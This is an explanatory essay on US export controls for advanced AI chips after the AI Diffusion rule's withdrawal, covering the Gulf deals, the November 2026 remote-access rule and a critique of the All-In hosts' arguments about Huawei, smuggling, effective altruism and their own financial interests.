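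The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, along with an executive order on exporting American AI. The order created the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models and software. Its stated aim, as quoted by Fudan University in China, is to strengthen American leadership by deploying such packages overseas. The programme promotes exports that must still comply with export controls, so it could not replace a rule about which exports needed a licence.

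On 26 February 2026, Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies for review. According to a document seen by Karen Freifeld of Reuters, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington. For 200,000 chips or more, Commerce was considering requiring the country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Commerce said there had been discussions about formalising its approach to the Saudi and Emirati deals, but that it would not return to the Biden rule, which it called burdensome.

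Like the Biden rule, the draft called for worldwide licensing, which BIS had considered essential in January 2025. It would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The drafters seem to have objected mainly to the Biden rule's tiers and fixed limits.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, after just over two weeks. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration about how to weigh AI dominance against national security.

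Meanwhile, the administration had written new rules for China. In July 2025 it reversed its April decision on the H20, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue, as Pillsbury recounts. The regulation that followed (Federal Register, 2026) allowed BIS to consider such sales case by case. It required an independent laboratory to test the chips and limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS published this regulation ten months before it published anything to replace the AI Diffusion rule.

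Members of Congress tried to fill some of the gaps. A few days before the withdrawal, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Senate voted in October 2025 to give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other embargoed countries, but negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control the rental of advanced chips through the cloud.

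### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed the same problem in the regulation that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore use them in a data centre abroad.

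The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and other embargoed countries. Data centres that already provided more than this had 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it did not consider a comparable threat.

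BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Like the AI Diffusion rule and the Gulf agreements, this exemption favours American operators, but it does not limit how much they can build in one country.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept the AI Diffusion rule's exception for manufacturers and its worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology. It removed the country limits, the validated end user scheme for data centres and the control on model weights.

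John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal may have affected the timing, but the idea predated it, as Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in August. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

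The Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s can now buy them without a licence, a national limit or approved guards, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. A new company in Singapore without an American parent needs a licence to import even one advanced chip. The AI Diffusion rule would have let it import almost 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

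## What was the hosts' case against the rule, and does it hold up?

The hosts argued against the AI Diffusion rule in two episodes in late May 2025, after BIS had announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The 17 May episode, *Trump's Big Week*, opened with Trump's Gulf trip, but nobody mentioned the rule in that discussion. Sacks was away. The guest, conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, liked the AI deals because he thought business ties would draw the Gulf states away from China, though he wanted the United States to attach conditions.

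Sacks returned on 24 May and described the trip in All-In's *Bond crisis looming?*. In that episode, he blamed the Biden administration's October 2023 chip controls for alienating the Gulf. He attacked the AI Diffusion rule by name a week later, in All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Sacks made most of the case against the rule, with support from Calacanis and Palihapitiya.

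### Huawei and the largest ecosystem

Sacks argued that the Gulf states would build AI data centres whatever Washington did. If they could not get American chips, they would be "forced to buy the Chinese tech stack", by which he meant Huawei's chips running DeepSeek's models. He compared the contest to competition between app stores, in which the platform with the most customers and developers becomes the standard. He wanted other countries to commit to American technology before China could catch up. A week later, he said that an American market share of 80 to 90 per cent would count as winning and that a Chinese share of 80 per cent would mean "big trouble".

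Leading AI developers and cloud providers also warned that the rule would encourage middle-tier countries to adopt Chinese equipment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Sacks's example was Malaysia, where a deputy minister had just announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026. The government quickly distanced itself from the announcement, and Sacks suspected it feared trouble with the United States. The episode showed that Huawei was looking for foreign customers. But if Sacks was right about why the government backed away, it also showed that Washington could discourage such sales without relaxing its export rules.

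Huawei's bigger problem was that it could not make enough chips. In June 2025 Jeffery Kessler, the official who had stopped enforcement of the rule, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. The best Ascend chip then on sale, the 910C, performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 35 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's B200. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs, together they would have been about as fast as 70,000 B200s. The Emirates alone reportedly expected to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

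Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, numbering in the low thousands, to customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not yet closed a deal. In September it reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, so Kessler's figure may have been low. Chris McGuire of CFR, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, and he expected that share to fall.

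The production figures show that a Gulf government turned away by Nvidia in 2025 could not have bought anything comparable from Huawei, and the rule's limits ran only to 2027. This is better evidence against Sacks than low Chinese chip exports, which would not refute him on their own because the rule never came into full effect and countries could still hope for American chips.

Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period. Governments plan data centres years ahead, and a country that Washington has placed in a lower group has a reason to consider a second supplier. He pointed to 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei had sold around the world before American companies had a good alternative. But Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell, which was not true of its AI chips. It is also unclear how much chips lock buyers in, since a data centre full of Nvidia hardware can run DeepSeek's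 models well.

Friedberg doubted that there was a race to win. He asked who had won the industrial revolution, and expected AI to make every country richer in much the same way. Sacks agreed that there was no finish line but thought China and the United States would compete anyway, because AI also has military uses. In January 2026, he appeared with Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, in All-In's *Inside America's AI Strategy* (2026). The discussion described the United States as ahead in models, chips and chipmaking equipment, and over-regulation as the danger.

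The ecosystem argument also applies to China, the largest market that American chipmakers were losing, but Sacks did not extend it to China in May 2025. He said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed all export controls, but that he supported those on China because its military could use the most powerful chips. By October he had moved somewhat closer to Huang's position, discussing the sale of "deprecated", or older, chips to China in Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China (Video)* (2025).

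### Smuggling

The other objection to the Gulf deals was that the chips might end up in China. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy described Trump's policy as a gamble that sales and innovation would make up for a higher risk of that, and considered it unclear which approach was right.

Sacks called smuggling from the Gulf a "totally fake concern". He said Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet containing 72 GPUs, was eight feet tall and weighed 3,600 pounds, and an inspector could visit a data centre and count the servers. Calacanis thought the Gulf states were so rich and ambitious that they would want to keep the chips. In April, though, he had considered it obvious that companies in Taiwan and Vietnam were reselling some of their chips.

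This argument is good for a large campus run mainly by American companies, because such a site is hard to hide and its operators would have a lot to lose. But many Nvidia chips come in machines small enough to ship easily. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server, for example, weighs about 130 kilograms.

Counting also requires inspectors, and Sacks had told All-In in the April episode on Nvidia's sales to China that BIS was understaffed and needed to do more monitoring and inspection. He also said that many Western companies ignored evasion because it was profitable. Two months later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

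Smugglers can deceive the inspectors who do come. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, once the real servers were gone, they set up dummy ones for inspectors to see.

There had been other cases by then. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure, and even the lowest number is too high to dismiss.

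Huang had used the same argument as Sacks in May 2025, telling reporters that there was no evidence of diversion and that the machines were too heavy to carry off in a backpack. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

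Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, although Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department was also investigating.

None of these cases went through the Gulf, where the evidence is much weaker. In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that investigators had traced organised smuggling to China from the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore. American officials had also worried about the Emirati company G42's ties to Chinese firms, including Huawei. G42 said it had removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

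Sacks's argument was therefore stronger for the Gulf than it would have been for the AI Diffusion rule as a whole. The rule also covered the Southeast Asian countries where most of the known diversion took place, though it would not have stopped every diversion route. In the TSMC case that Sacks described in April, which Reuters had covered earlier that month, the customer was the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. BIS addressed that problem in a separate regulation for chip manufacturers, issued two days after the AI Diffusion rule.

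Sacks also dismissed the fear that China would steal intellectual property from Gulf data centres. He said China already had at least one of every machine in them and still could not copy the chips, because the finished product does not reveal the hundreds or thousands of steps needed to make it. That is right about chips, but BIS was mainly worried about model weights, which can be copied as files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

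People can also use a server without smuggling it by renting access, which leaves the machine where inspectors counted it. BIS restricted this kind of renting in its November 2026 rule.

### How restrictive was the rule?

At the end of May, Sacks described the rule as a "global licensing framework" that placed "extreme restrictions" on the spread of computing power. It was a global licensing framework, but whether its restrictions were extreme depended on the buyer, because the rule had exceptions for companies from allied countries, small purchases and approved data-centre operators.

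The restrictions were severe for a middle-tier government with very large plans of its own, such as the Emirates, because the basic limit under ordinary licences was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years.

Sacks went further when he said that the Biden administration had told the Gulf states they could not have chips or build data centres. He had been more accurate a week earlier, when he said that the October 2023 controls required a licence for every GPU and left the region in a "holding pattern". Approvals were slow, but the administration granted some. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that licences from the Biden years had allowed it to put the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates. That is about 6,800 H100s if the company was comparing 16-bit speeds.

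In September 2025 the Trump administration let Microsoft send the Emirates the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. On the same basis, these equal about 19,000 H100s, well under half of what the AI Diffusion rule would have let the Emirates import under ordinary licences. As an approved American company, Microsoft would not have needed to use that allowance.

The AI Diffusion rule had an exception for small purchases, so small buyers in the Gulf would have been better off under it than under the October 2023 controls. Sacks was right that Gulf governments resented the American licensing system, but most of their experience of it came from the 2023 controls.

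### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Sacks's last argument was about the motives of the rule's supporters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and some of its members prioritise the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Sacks told the other hosts that the movement wanted "global compute governance", meaning international control of AI through access to chips. He saw the AI Diffusion rule, the 2023 AI order and the government's AI Safety Institute as parts of that programme, and thought their supporters were now posing as China hawks to win over Republicans.

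He based this on links between three groups: effective altruists, Biden's officials and Anthropic. The facts about people and money were mostly right:

- The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which gave large grants for work on AI risk.
- Holden Karnofsky, who had helped found and run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Karnofsky was handing out the money, but he had left in 2024 and was working at Anthropic by early 2025.
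- Tarun Chhabra, who had led work on technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council, joined Anthropic after leaving government.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, did too. Her institute tested models and wrote guidance, and did not administer export controls.

The rule also shared ideas with researchers at groups funded by Open Philanthropy. One was RAND, which received money for AI research and published a long report in 2024 on protecting model weights from theft. Another was CNAS, the source of the smuggling estimate above. Researchers in this network had been writing about controlling computing power for years before BIS issued the rule.

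But Sacks did not show that officials wanted the rule because of effective altruism, and there was a simpler explanation. Chhabra had been a China specialist at the Brookings Institution before he joined the Biden administration, and in 2021 he co-edited a book on China's growing power, so he had no need to rebrand himself as a hawk. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, argued that the United States had to keep its lead in AI and chip design. BIS had cited national security and diversion. Someone could have supported the rule for any of these reasons without caring about effective altruism.

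Sacks also pointed out that neither the 2023 order nor the rule would have prevented AI from escaping human control. That is a fair criticism of anyone who presented them as a solution, but it fits poorly with his theory that this danger motivated the people who wrote them. A supporter of compute governance could reply that a government has to know where the chips are before it can do anything else.

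A week before BIS issued the rule, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for strong chip controls in a Wall Street Journal article written with Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser and one of Washington's best-known China hawks. In its April comments on the rule, Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding and proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments. It mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

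Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule, since limits on foreign data centres would have held back some possible competitors. Palihapitiya said the company's warnings about AI tended to coincide with its fundraising. He did not go through the dates on the show, and Anthropic raised money so often that many of its statements would have fallen close to a funding round anyway. Sacks thought Anthropic's leaders believed what they were saying.

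### The hosts' own interests

The hosts had money at stake too. Sacks sold some of his technology holdings, including Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The White House gave him ethics waivers, and ethics experts questioned how much the waivers allowed. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. It is hard to tell whether these investments would have inclined him for or against the AI Diffusion rule, because start-ups might benefit from a larger market for American technology but also from having more chips left in the United States.

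Palihapitiya had a more direct interest. On 17 May he told listeners that Groq, the chip company he had helped start about ten years earlier, had announced a Saudi deal worth about $1.7 billion to build data centres for running AI models. He called the Saudis "exceptional partners" and argued in the same discussion that Trump's Gulf agreements were historic.

He also said that Groq was the only company of its kind with an American export licence for this work. If so, the licensing system was protecting Groq from competitors in Saudi Arabia, and Palihapitiya stood to lose if Washington made it easier for other companies to sell there. His attack on Nvidia in April, however, targeted Groq's largest rival. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its chief executive.
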